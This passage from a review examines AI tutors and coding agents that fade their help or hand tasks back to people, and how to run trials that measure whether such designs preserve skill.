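The second row, which the paper emphasises, does not measure the same thing for all three tutors. For the unrestricted tutor, it counts sessions that produced a complete program. For the other two, it counts sessions in which the safety rule applied. When that rule applies, the question-only tutor's printed instruction is to give a concrete hint of 50 to 100 words. CoMeT wrote complete programs in the chat about as often as the unrestricted tutor did, so 6.1% is not the share of learners who got a complete program from it.

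The comparison between 16.0% and 6.1% is fairer because both tutors had the same safety rule. 21 people got badly stuck or gave up with the question-only tutor, and 8 did with CoMeT. That advantage is real, but part of it follows from CoMeT's design. CoMeT can make individual decisions for a learner, so it could make several without ever triggering the safety rule.

People found CoMeT less frustrating than the question-only tutor and more frustrating than the other tutor, and both differences were statistically significant. But when the researchers asked at the end which tutor had been most frustrating, 40 people named CoMeT and 40 named the question-only tutor, so CoMeT's advantage over pure questioning is probably small.

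Learners put as much effort into their approach with CoMeT as with the question-only tutor, although CoMeT wrote more than five times as much code. A tutor can apparently write much of the code and still leave the thinking to the learner. Learners also credited CoMeT with less of the finished work than the unrestricted tutor, which had written fewer lines. They may have been right, since they had made more of the decisions. But people in the steering experiments also felt in control while a computer was quietly correcting them, so learners' sense of their own contribution is weak evidence of what they could do alone.

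The study did not measure learning or retention. Nobody took a test without the tutor, participants did everything in one sitting, and the analysis included only people who had completed all three tasks. Completing a task does not show that a learner made the right decisions. The three test cases for the bus-fare program use only the times 8:00 and 12:00, so a program that wrongly charged the peak fare at 9:00 would pass.

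### When reducing help worked

CoMeT returned to its lightest prompt 551 times, and the researchers coded what the learner had written before 515 of those returns. The learner had answered the tutor's question in only 282 of the coded cases. In many of the others, the learner had pasted in a plan or program without replying.

The researchers counted a reduction as successful if CoMeT did not later have to make the decision itself. The table shows how often CoMeT had to make the decision, as a share of all decisions still open at the time.

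| What the learner had written | Open decisions | Later made by the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of a decision | 669 | 30.3% |
| A pasted plan or program | 332 | 25.9% |
| A claim to be finished or to understand | 49 | 20.4% |
| A request to build | 86 | 33.7% |
| Something about a different decision | 20 | 65.0% |

Hou and colleagues conclude that the length and depth of a reply hardly matter, and that the tutor can safely reduce help if the reply addresses the decision at issue. Among the replies they could classify, the tutor later made 28.8% of the decisions when the reply addressed the decision and 40.3% when it did not. The 95% interval for the difference is 2.1 to 22.4 percentage points.

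This rule is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from very few cases. The tutor later made 29 of the 72 open off-target decisions, and 13 of those 29 were among the 20 decisions in the last row of the table. Without that row, the tutor made 16 of the remaining 52, or about 31%, which is close to the on-target rate, so nearly all of the difference between the two groups comes from those 20 decisions.

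The measure of success is also lenient. CoMeT makes a decision only after a learner has failed to use several prompts, so a learner who writes "it's fine" and stops asking can count as a success. That could explain why brief claims to be finished scored highest on it, though that result comes from only 49 decisions.

Still, it makes sense to check whether a reply is about the right decision before checking how much it contains. The researchers recommend this for the next version of CoMeT, whose fallback currently depends on length. A newer model than Haiku 4.5 would probably also judge a reply's relevance better.

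### Trials that tested what students had learned

To test fading directly, researchers would reduce a language model's help in stages for one group, keep it constant for another, and later test both groups without help. None of the trials described here did this, but some tested related designs.

Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, studied delayed AI help. In an online course in 2023, 97 graduate students compared correct and incorrect programs and wrote hints for whoever had made the mistakes. One group worked alone, and another could see an AI-written hint whenever they liked. A third had to write their own hint first, then saw the AI's and revised their own.

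The third group wrote the best hints and found more of the mistakes than the students without AI. They also spent more than twice as long on the first exercise as either of the other groups. The groups' scores on a test at the end of the course did not differ significantly. Two exercises are not much practice, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit. The help also worked the same way in both weeks, so the trial tested delayed help but not fading.

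In a 2026 experiment by Bassner and colleagues, which Hou's team describes as the closest to its own, some students used an unrestricted assistant and others used a tutor that could not write code. Both groups scored higher on the task than students without AI, but neither gained more knowledge. A tutor's behavior is therefore not enough to infer learning, since students can learn no more from a tutor that withholds code than they would without AI.

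Reihanian, Hou and Sun (2025) are more optimistic in *From Pilots to Practices*, a broader review of 32 studies of generative AI in university computer science. They found that tutors that gave graduated hints and withheld solutions consistently had more positive effects on how students worked than unrestricted chat did. But they chose the 32 from 59 eligible studies, keeping those that described their methods and results in enough detail, and this excluded some studies with null results. They warn that the full record is probably more mixed, and they list long-term skill retention and comparisons between kinds of restriction among the main gaps.

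### Learning modes in general chatbots

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer a way to make their chatbots teach instead of giving answers. The companies' documentation describes chatbots that question students and adjust somewhat to their level, but it includes no rule for reducing help as a student improves.

According to OpenAI's help page *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, study mode can ask students what they already know, explain a topic in layers and quiz them, though it sometimes gives a direct answer. If memory is on, it may use earlier chats to recall a student's goals, preferred style of explanation or past topics. However, a record that a student has studied enzymes doesn't show what they can explain without help. OpenAI advises students who find the mode too basic to ask for harder questions, so students make the adjustment themselves, as operators do with adaptable automation.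 In 2025, OpenAI was exploring ways to track progress across conversations, but the current help page does not list this as a feature.

Anthropic's *Navigating AI in education together* describes Claude's learning mode as a tutor that leads students to answers through Socratic questioning. Learning used to be one of Claude's default styles, but it is now an optional skill that users have to install and activate, as Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* explains. That page covers installation and doesn't mention reducing help.

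Google's version, Guided Learning, comes closest to adjusting its help. In *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively*, Meares (2025) describes using it to learn Spanish. The tutor matched its guidance to a beginner's level, checked understanding after each explanation, and suggested what to study next. But neither Meares nor Heymans mentions a rule for withdrawing support over successive sessions.

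In November 2026, Google announced that it was bringing Guided Learning to Search and Google Classroom (company account in Phillips, 2026, *Designing responsible AI for learning*). Guided Learning will be the default chatbot in Classroom, according to *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes* (Meltzer, 2026). Google still describes it as asking step-by-step questions instead of giving final answers (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*).

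These products may adjust more than their documentation suggests, since a language model can respond to signs of progress without an explicit rule. But teachers cannot plan around unspecified behaviour, and students can often avoid it. Users can normally turn off ChatGPT's study mode by deleting a label from the message box. Some institutions can make the mode compulsory for regular conversations, and parents can schedule it for a teenager's linked account. The schedule applies only to new conversations, so a teenager can carry on in an old one.

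## Assistants and agents that leave work for their users

People who give a job to an AI agent, a program that carries out many steps by itself, usually just want the job done, whereas a student who turns on a chatbot's study mode wants to learn, at least at that moment. Any work the agent leaves to its users takes up their time, so the work has to be worth practising.

Suppose customers of an online shop complain that some discount codes take money off twice. An agent could return the whole repair to an engineer, or only one piece of it:

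- the diagnosis (why does the discount apply twice, and only for some customers?)
- a design decision (may customers combine two codes at all?)
- one function (the few lines that work out the new total)

Writing the function gives the user practice at doing the task. Making the decision exercises the judgement a reviewer needs, and diagnosing the problem comes closest to taking over when something fails. Doing the whole repair gives practice at all three but takes the longest.

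Some software teams already leave diagnosing bugs to AI. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of software engineering, describes developers who knowingly accept code before they can explain it, and calls the result "comprehension debt". One developer said that when a bug appears in code nobody understands, the team asks the AI to find and fix it, then runs regression tests to check that existing features still work. This keeps the software running, but the engineers get no practice at finding faults and will understand the code even less when the next bug appears.

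### Sending some tasks to people on purpose

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose a framework for deciding which agent or person should get each task. They expect agents to take most routine work and leave people the unusual cases and serious failures, which is the problem Bainbridge described. They suggest that the system should "perhaps occasionally" give people tasks it would otherwise give an agent, purely to maintain their skills. Without this practice, people might still be able to delegate work but no longer judge the results. Experts could also be required to explain their judgements in writing, or to list in advance how a decision might go wrong.

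Tomašev and colleagues have a more detailed plan for junior staff, which combines fading with task return. Juniors usually build expertise by repeating small, narrow tasks, which agents are likely to take over first. Under the plan, the system would track each junior's skills and assign tasks at the edge of what that person can do. The agent would work alongside the junior and provide templates or partly finished work, then withdraw this support as the junior became proficient.

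This proposal has not been tested in an experiment, and it depends on knowing the limits of a person's ability. Proximal State Nudging could estimate these in a driving simulator by comparing attempts with and without help, but few offices have records of both for writing contracts or fixing software.

Under the framework, human overseers also put extra effort into critical or uncertain cases, while routine cases go through smoothly so that people don't start approving everything by habit. This is sensible for catching errors, but practice is safest on cases where a mistake does little harm, so a team needs separate rules for choosing which cases to check and which to practise on.

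*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar sorting for medical training, based on what the learner and the AI each know. The four groups are tasks the AI does for the learner, tasks where it extends an experienced person's abilities, tasks where it supports a learner who does the reasoning, and "non-negotiable" tasks, which learners practise with human experts instead of AI. A task can change group as the learner improves. This is also a conceptual scheme, and its first group is risky because the learner can neither do nor check those tasks. A supervisor would have to check the AI's work, and someone would have to decide when the learner should start attempting the tasks.

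### Coding tools that leave marked pieces

At least one widely used coding agent already returns small pieces of work. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes an optional Learning style, in which Claude writes the routine code and leaves a few lines for the user wherever there is a real design decision. For example, a user might ask for a program that retries failed payments:

1. Claude writes the code that contacts the payment provider.
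2. It leaves the function that decides which failures to retry, and marks the place with the comment "TODO(human)".
3. It explains what it has built, what the user should write and what to consider, such as the danger of charging a customer twice.
4. It waits while the user writes the function.
5. It comments on the user's code and continues with the rest.

The agent chooses which pieces to leave to the user by the kind of code. The documentation mentions error handling, data structures and business rules with more than one valid approach. A plugin with the same purpose, Anthropic's *Learning Output Style*, has the user write 5 to 10 lines at a time and leaves configuration and other obvious code to Claude. This is a good rule because it avoids pointless typing and gives people practice at decisions they will still need to judge when an agent writes everything.

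But the documentation doesn't describe any estimate of the user's skill, any schedule, or any change as the user improves. Under the published rule, a beginner and an expert would get the same requests. The examples also all involve writing new code, so someone could use the style for a year without ever diagnosing a fault. Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* presents the style as an option for people starting to code as a career or hobby, who may not mind these limits. The style is less suitable for keeping an experienced engineer in practice.

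Users can also switch the style off with one command, and Anthropic notes that a style is an instruction to the model, so "nothing enforces it". The style doesn't apply to most subagents, the helper programs that Claude can give parts of a job, so they may return complete code. A team could write its own style that asks for a diagnosis every few days, but Anthropic recommends a separate feature, called a hook, for anything that must happen every time.

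GitHub (2026) describes a planning mode for its command-line agent, Copilot CLI, in which the agent asks the user about design decisions before it writes any code, to catch misunderstandings and keep the user in control. Answering these questions may also give users some practice at judging designs, but the agent can offer a list of possible answers, and picking from a list is easier than noticing that a decision needs to be made.

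### Explaining the work instead of doing it

Another approach is to let the agent do everything and also teach the user. Mastykarz, a developer, argues on a personal blog that nobody needs to remember every command, but that people used to form a mental model of a program by working slowly to get it running. *Agents That Teach* (2026) presents SHIELD, a system that turns a coding agent's own reasoning into short lessons outside the main flow of work. Its designers left measuring the effect on learning for future work. Such lessons probably help most with unfamiliar technology, because engineers who already understand a technology need practice more than explanation.

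Making users explain the code has better support. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) compared two groups of novices who used the same language model for the same task. One group had to explain the AI's code before using it. Both groups' software worked equally well, but when they later had to repair it without AI, the success rate was 38 percentage points higher in the group that had explained the code. A training course by makandra, which appears to describe the same experiment, gives the rates as 62% and 23%. It also reports that people who had written everything by hand were the best at fixing the bug but never finished the feature.

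That is a large effect on a useful ability. But people repaired the program they had just built, so the result mainly shows that they understood that program. It does not show that they got better at repairing software in general, or that experienced engineers would benefit as much. Having people explain the code is still an attractive compromise for an employer, because those who did so also finished the work.

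### Showing people how much they hand over

A system can also leave the choice entirely to users and show them what they are handing over. *Designing Against Deskilling* tested this in a preregistered online experiment with 704 adults. Participants practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without help. One group had no AI, and the other four had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only if they explicitly asked for it.

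Two of these four groups got "metacognitive feedback" after each problem, on how they were managing their own learning. It described how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding, but didn't advise them to use the assistant less. Two groups, including one that got the feedback, had a points system. A correct answer earned 10 points without AI or with general guidance, 5 after asking for an intermediate result, and 1 after asking for the full answer.

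| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not applicable | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about half (odds ratio 1.51, 95% interval 0.98 to 2.33). The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so these results estimate the effect of the feedback itself. The gain in test scores was about a third of a question on a six-question test. The researchers had planned one-tailed tests, and both results would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance in a two-tailed test.

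The feedback seems to have worked by breaking the habit of asking for full answers. About 38% of people who got only the feedback asked for at least one full answer, almost the same as with AI alone. But after asking for one answer, people asked for the next one 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without it. The points made people use the assistant less, but did not significantly reduce requests for full answers or improve test scores.

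The title overstates what this experiment could show. People practised for one short session and took the test immediately, so they had no time to lose a skill. Access to the AI did not significantly lower scores, and people with feedback did about as well as people with no AI. One likely reason is that this assistant gave answers only when explicitly asked, and fewer than 40% of the people with AI alone ever asked for one. A coding agent, by contrast, completes the job unless someone stops it.

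People in the experiment who asked for more full answers also scored lower, even after the researchers adjusted for confidence. Each 10-percentage-point increase in these requests was associated with 32% lower odds of a correct test answer. This is only a correlation, since people chose how often to ask, and those who found fractions hard had more reason to.

### Thinking aloud in two game studies

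The two studies in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) also let people choose how to use an assistant. In the first, 139 people played the last moves of a Connect Four game with an AI coach, then solved a similar puzzle alone. In the second, 111 people played the last moves of an Othello game with the coach, then solved two puzzles alone. Another 100 people played all three Othello puzzles without AI. The researchers gave the coach the best next move each time, so its advice was reliable, and it would reveal the move to anyone who asked.

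In both games, people who more often described their own thinking to the assistant did better alone afterwards (the correlation in Othello was 0.36). People who more often asked for the next move did better while they had help (0.38) but worse alone (−0.22). One player typed little more than "now?" for 68 seconds, won the assisted game with 33 of the 64 discs, and then averaged 24 alone. Another player, who described the assistant as unhelpful, never asked for a move, lost the assisted game with 19 discs, and then averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best score in the study.

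On average, the assistant raised the Othello score from 21.5 to 27.3 discs during the assisted game. In the games that followed, people who had used it scored only 0.25 discs more than people who had never had it, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Only those who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages clearly outscored the group without AI, by 1.8 discs a game.

These results don't show that thinking aloud improves people's play, because participants chose how to talk to the assistant, and those who explained their ideas may have been paying more attention to the board. People's first moves and self-rated skill could not explain the result, but Li and colleagues point out that these were weak measures of ability. The only causal result is about the assistant's replies. When the researchers rewrote players' messages and kept everything else the same, a direct request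 for a move led to more direct answers, and a question about the previous move led to more description of the board.

An agent could apply this by asking engineers for their own choice and reason before it shows a recommendation. That would be reasonable to try, but neither the game studies nor the feedback experiment tested returning tasks to people on a schedule. In all of them, people decided for themselves, within a single session, how much to hand over.

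### A schedule for a team of five

A hypothetical team of five engineers has an agent that handles 40 change requests a week, and the engineers spend half an hour reviewing each change. The team then has the agent return four requests a week for engineers to do by hand, at 3 hours each. Each returned request takes 2.5 hours more than reviewing the agent's change would, so the four add 10 hours of work, or 5% of the team's 200-hour week. If a colleague also reviews the handwritten changes, the added work rises to 12 hours.

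The agent was saving 100 hours a week compared with doing all 40 requests by hand. Returning a tenth of the requests gives up 10 of those hours, which most employers could accept. It is harder to say whether this gives the engineers enough practice. The delegation share is now 0.9, and each engineer writes four changes every five weeks. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, that share could hold skill at 0.53 or 0.05, depending on how fast skill erodes with disuse.

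Smaller pieces make the practice more frequent. The extra times below are assumptions, apart from the 2.5 hours for a whole request:

| Piece returned | Extra time for each | Number for 10 hours a week | Number for each engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request | 2.5 hours | 4 | 0.8 |
| Diagnosis | 1 hour | 10 | 2 |
| One function | 30 minutes | 20 | 4 |
| One design decision | 15 minutes | 40 | 8 |

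Instead of doing four whole requests, the engineers could spend the same effort making one design decision in every request the agent handles. A team that mainly needs good reviewers might prefer that. But someone who practises only the pieces never has to work out where one piece ends and the next begins, so a mixture is probably better, such as two whole requests and five diagnoses.

If the team does return four whole requests, it could choose them like this:

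1. Set aside anything urgent, anything that could expose customers' data, and anything the team can't easily undo. Say this leaves 28 of the 40.
2. Set aside requests that would teach nobody anything, such as changing the text on a button. Say this leaves 19.
3. Draw one of the 19 at random and give it to whichever engineer is next in line. This is mainly a check on what people can still do alone.
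4. Match two more to the engineers who have gone longest without that kind of work. Someone who last traced a database fault in the spring gets the report of slow searches.
5. Give the fourth to a junior, at the edge of what they have managed so far. If they can reliably change one function, the next request might involve two functions that depend on each other.

Some evidence supports matching cases to people instead of following a fixed rota. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) simulated a workflow with several specialised stages and too little human review to cover them all. Each review developed both the person's expertise and the AI's. Assigning reviews according to the abilities developed so far worked better than the best schedule fixed in advance, and a simple priority rule kept nearly all of the gain. The simulation covered reviewing, not manual work, but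 it suggests that a team can get most of the benefit without complicated software.

The team should also decide in advance when to change the number of requests it returns. It could return more if engineers start failing the random cases or taking much longer over them, and fewer after several good quarters. But one random case a week gives only 13 results a quarter. If the team returned more work whenever engineers failed at least four of the 13, it would have only about a 58% chance in a given quarter of detecting a fall in their true success rate from 90% to 70%. The team can't simply add the other returned cases to the sample, because it chose them to be difficult for the people who got them. It makes sense to respond sooner to clearer signs, such as an incident in which nobody could explain the failing code.

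The team should return a fixed number of requests per engineer rather than a fixed percentage. If the agent starts handling 80 requests a week, four returned requests still give each engineer as much practice as before, so the higher volume alone is no reason to return more.

### How far the analogy with cockpits and tutors holds

Landings are similar enough that an airline can roughly judge how much practice a pilot has had by counting them. Office tasks vary far more. Four change requests could all involve the same simple part of a program, and a lawyer could review twenty leases without seeing the kind of clause that causes trouble. A schedule for office work therefore has to track which kinds of work a person has done. The next serious problem may still be of a new kind. This is a good reason to include diagnosis, because much of the method carries over from one fault to another.

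Users can also avoid a returned task by switching tools. An engineer can paste the task into another chatbot and submit the result as their own, whereas a pilot cannot bring a second autopilot on board. The team then gives up its assistant's help on the task without anyone getting the practice. Blocking other tools might work in a secure office, but elsewhere the schedule for returning tasks depends on people wanting it to work.

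Employers want output too, and no regulator requires them to keep programmers in practice the way pilots' employers must. In the model by Singh and colleagues, a firm pays for less practice as its AI becomes more reliable. A cost of 5% looks small, but a firm can easily cut practice before a deadline, and the harm may not appear until years later.

Unlike a flight crew, a team whose agent stops working can often wait or use another one, so in many offices being able to take over matters less than noticing bad work. Most office mistakes are also easier to undo than a bad landing, so returning real tasks to people is safer than it is in a cockpit.

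Agents also differ from tutors in that a tutor is meant to withdraw its help completely, while engineers are meant to keep using the agent. The exception is people who are still learning the job. Trainees on makandra's course get some grounding before they move on to agents that write most of the code.

The hardest objection is that agents now write most of the code at some firms, so practice at writing it may prepare people for a job that no longer exists. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers still plan and closely supervise their agents' work and refuse to let agents drive the design. But some expected never to "go back to writing code manually". Participants in the discussions behind *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) expected future developers to need a good understanding of their organisation's goals so they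 can help agents turn them into software. The paper itself suggests that agents will hold most of the engineering knowledge.

If that is right, a team should return decisions, reviews and diagnoses to people and leave most of the typing to the assistant. But it is too early to drop manual work entirely. The same paper warns that an organisation can gradually lose the knowledge it needs to change or audit software that still runs well. People probably still need some practice writing code to learn to judge it.

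### Consent and the charge of paternalism

An agent that holds back work it could do, for the user's own good, can be accused of paternalism. Adults can decide for themselves which skills to keep. Someone who uses an assistant to fill in a tax return has no duty to understand tax, and would have good reason to be annoyed if the assistant left a page blank for them to practice on. In private use, an assistant should hand tasks back only if the user asks it to.

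At work, other people depend on the result, so practice benefits them as well as the user. A hospital can require doctors to stay able to work without AI because patients bear the risk if they can't. An employer can treat such practice as part of the job and pay for the time, as with any other training. This argument is much weaker where a mistake would do little harm and somebody else could easily correct it. The system should also be honest about why it is leaving a task to the user. If it falsely claims that it can't do the task, the user has no chance to agree to the practice or object.

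Another reply is to inform people without restricting them, as the metacognitive feedback did. Participants could still get every answer. *Designing Against Deskilling* suggests that an ordinary assistant could do the same, for example by telling a student that it has solved five similar calculus problems for them this week and made the difficult choice each time, then offering practice on that step. Few people could call this paternalistic. But the messages could become tiresome, and people who see them all day will probably stop reading them.

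Users can also consent in advance. They could choose which skills to keep and how many tasks to take back each week, and still refuse any particular task. Agreeing to this is easier when work is quiet than in the middle of an urgent job. However, the people who most need practice may be the least likely to volunteer. In the fractions experiment, people with less confidence in their ability asked for more full answers and did worse on the test. Satisfaction is also a poor guide, as the Othello player who learned a lot from an "unhelpful" assistant shows. A fairer approach is to let people try the schedule for a month, show them how they did on the unaided tasks, and then ask whether they want to continue.

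An employee may not be entirely free to refuse when a manager asks for consent. Tomašev and colleagues warn against systems that make people feel micromanaged by algorithms, yet their plan for juniors requires the system to track each person's skills. A record of failed practice tasks could easily end up in a performance review. Once people suspected this, they would choose easy tasks or get another chatbot to do them, and the record would no longer show what anyone could do alone. The team should agree at the start who can see the results, and keep them out of decisions about pay and promotion.

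## Testing whether the design preserves skill

The team of five engineers could keep to its schedule for a year, pass most of the random cases, and still not know whether the schedule had helped, because the engineers might have stayed just as skilled with the agent doing everything. To find out, researchers have to compare people who work under different arrangements and test them without help more than once.

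### When to test

A trial of a fading design could run like this:

1. Everyone takes an unaided test before using the design.
2. The researchers randomly assign people to the design or to a comparison group, and everyone practises for the same length of time.
3. Everyone takes a second unaided test within a day of the last practice session.
4. Everyone takes a third unaided test after a gap. Trattner suggests 7 to 14 days, with later tests as well for tools that people will use repeatedly at work or in education.

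The first test measures people's skill at the start, the second measures what they can do just after the help ends, and the third measures what they can still do later. The groups' ranking can change between the second and third tests, as it did by a small margin in the CPR study.

Under task return, operators keep getting the task back for as long as the scheme runs, so there is no last practice session. The unaided tests should therefore be repeated every few months to catch a slow decline. A test after a period with no manual work would instead show how long the skill would last if the employer dropped the scheme.

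Taking a test is also practice, so all groups should take the same tests. For someone who handles one case a month by hand, a test with 20 cases could do more to preserve skill than the scheme itself. Trattner also suggests randomly excusing part of each group from the middle test, to see how much taking it affects scores on the final one. If removing help from real decisions could hurt someone, the test should use a simulation or past cases.

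### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison group | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Constant help | Does reducing help or returning tasks preserve any skill? |
| No help, everything done by hand | How much skill do people give up by having help at all? |
| Same amount of manual work, at random times | Does the rule for choosing the moment matter? |

The third group works like the yoked control in Prinzel's EEG experiment. If it does as well as the group with the full design, a fixed schedule would probably be enough, without sensors or estimates of skill.

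Whether practising with AI appears to improve skill can depend on the comparison group. In Trattner's hypothetical example, people who practised with AI later score 70% when working alone, as do people who practised by hand, while people who did not practise score 60%. Practising with AI therefore looks ten points better than not practising, but no better than practising by hand.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a "skilling effect" as how well people do without help after using it repeatedly, minus how well they would have done if they had never had it. They interpret a negative effect as deskilling. But the effect would also be negative if both groups improved and the helped group improved less, so the test before the trial is still necessary.

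They propose a trial in which some people always have help, some never do, some start at staggered times and some stop at staggered times. Comparing people who stop after one month, two months and so on with people who never had help shows whether the effect grows with use. The drawback is that each subgroup is small. Of the 274 trials of algorithmic assistance in their review, only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

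When a scheme returns random cases to people, comparing those cases with the rest shows what the machine adds today. The comparison can't show how the machine has affected people's skill, because the same people handle both kinds of case and have all been using the machine.

Comparing people only with their own past is an even weaker test. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists objections to Budzyń's colonoscopy study: it had only 19 doctors, the patients in the before and after periods differed in ways that affect detection, and two secondary measures did not fall significantly. The last objection is the least convincing, because a study this small could easily miss a real fall.

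### Scores with help, satisfaction and hours

Help can improve people's work whether they learn more or less from doing it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 0.89 on a programming task, and students without it scored 0.69. On an unaided quiz 48 hours later, the AI group scored 0.39 and the other group scored 0.52.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 supervised minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students who were allowed to use AI wrote better essays and did better on unaided tests, by 7.2 percentage points immediately and 3.9 a week later. The students who had AI do the writing lost their advantage when they wrote alone a week later. But they were only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people,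 and had chosen to work that way.

Satisfaction is no more reliable. Students in *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026) rated a general-purpose AI as more helpful than a tutor that only made recommendations, but the software tests written with it did not cover significantly more of the requirements. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), programmers with and without AI both enjoyed the task, but those with AI scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz.

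Sometimes people prefer what teaches them more. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, had 400 adults practise writing equations. Compared with people who read explanations, those whom a tutor questioned after each mistake found the session more interesting and less frustrating, and they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on questions like the practice problems. With only a satisfaction survey, a designer could not distinguish this case from those in which people prefer what teaches them less.

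Hours of practice show only that people had a chance to learn. Researchers still need to record those hours so they can tell whether a scheme failed or nobody followed it. According to Gan and Gan, government auditors found in 2016 that the US aviation regulator, which had encouraged manual flying, was not in a good position to determine how often pilots flew manually. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviewed research on general-purpose assistants and found no design that linked people's usage records, on a meaningful scale, to how much the same people retained when later tested without help.

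Tests of unaided work should record time as well as accuracy, because people who lose skill can slow down without making more mistakes. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had previously had cheap access to AI solved logic puzzles alone as accurately as people who had never had it, but took an average of 112 seconds instead of 92. A pilot or nurse who works more slowly may act too late.

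### When a higher catch rate hides a loss

A reviewer can catch every error by rejecting everything. Signal detection theory deals with this by separating the ability to tell flawed work from sound work, called discriminability, from the willingness to call something flawed. Discriminability is

*d*′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of sound work wrongly flagged),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half is in the middle, so *z*(0.5) = 0, and *z*(0.05) = −1.645.

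Suppose a reviewer takes two unaided tests three months apart:

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 50% | 65% |
| False alarms | 5% | 15% |
| *z* of errors caught | 0 | 0.385 |
| *z* of false alarms | −1.645 | −1.036 |
| *d*′ | 1.645 | 1.421 |

The reviewer has become more suspicious and worse at telling good work from bad, but a manager who counts only the errors caught will think the reviewer has improved. With the original ability to tell them apart, a reviewer who flagged 15% of sound work would catch about 73% of errors. If the reviewer went back to flagging 5% of sound work, they would now catch about 41% of errors.

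One pair of tests is not enough to prove this, though. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases measures a *d*′ of 1.645 with a standard error of about 0.25. The difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 0.32, so a fall of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. Averaging over about 16 reviewers would give an 80% chance of detecting the fall, if they had all declined by the same amount. Adding sound cases also helps, because false alarms are rare and their rate is hard to estimate. With 400 sound cases, the standard error of a single test falls to 0.16.

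### Gan and Gan's measurement protocol

Under the protocol, testers first identify the errors that people must catch and the information people would still have if the automatic checker failed. Reviewers then judge new cases whose correct answers independent experts have already established. If real errors are too rare, the testers plant known ones in work they have already verified. They test the reviewers with the checker, the reviewers without it, and the checker alone.

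The squares of *d*′ add up for independent sources, so subtracting the reviewers' square from the combined square gives the checker's contribution. In Gan and Gan's illustration, reviewers have a *d*′ of 1.645 alone and 2.993 with the checker. The squares are 2.71 and 8.96, so the checker adds 6.25. If the checker's squared *d*′ when working alone were also 6.25, the reviewers would be making full use of it. If it were about 9, the reviewers would be adding nothing, either because they notice the same errors as the checker or because they defer to it.

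Repeating the unaided test measures the rate at which skill survives, which an organisation needs to work out how large a reserve to hold. For the reviewer above, the square falls from 2.71 to 2.02 over three months. Gan and Gan subtract what people without the training would score, 0.25 in their illustration, which leaves 2.46 and 1.77, so about 72% of the trained skill has survived. That is about 90% a month if the reviewer did no relevant practice. If there was some practice, its contribution has to be estimated from work records. The analysis should pool many people and tests because one reviewer's scores are so noisy.

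Nobody has yet used the protocol to follow a workforce over time. Its formula for *d*′ also assumes that scores for flawed and sound work have the same spread, and testers should check this assumption.

### Tests that are too familiar, hidden tools and dropout

A test with planted errors only measures whether people catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. If the practice cases contain the same kinds, people may pass the test from memory. Trattner recommends using new items that range from cases similar to the practice ones to cases that need the same method in another subject. One item can also reveal the answer to another. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, participants scrolled between quiz questions to work out the answers, so the researchers split the quiz into separate pages.

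People may also use help they are not supposed to have. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway. After stricter warnings, 25% still did, so the researchers moved to another recruitment platform where they could check screen recordings. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) also required recordings. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimates that 13% of its control group used AI, but about half of these cases were identified only by sudden jumps in word count.

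Hidden help during practice makes the groups more alike. If a quarter of the no-help group gets the same help as the other group, a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations shrinks to a measured difference of 0.225. Hidden help during the test is worse because it can make a loss of skill look like a gain. Rismanchian and colleagues found an 85% rise in the odds of a correct answer on word problems when tests were unsupervised, whereas supervised tests had shown a fall.

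Dropout can bias results in either direction. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment on developers' speed that randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. One completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. In a trial of skill, the people who depend most on the tool may be the ones who leave. If a fifth of a group skips the final test and would have averaged 50%, while the rest average 70%, the measured average is 70% but the whole group's would have been 66%.

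Researchers should try to test everyone they assigned, including people who abandoned the scheme, and report how many are missing from each group. They should base any exclusions on the first test. In the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, exclusions based partly on practice scores removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group.

### How many people a trial needs

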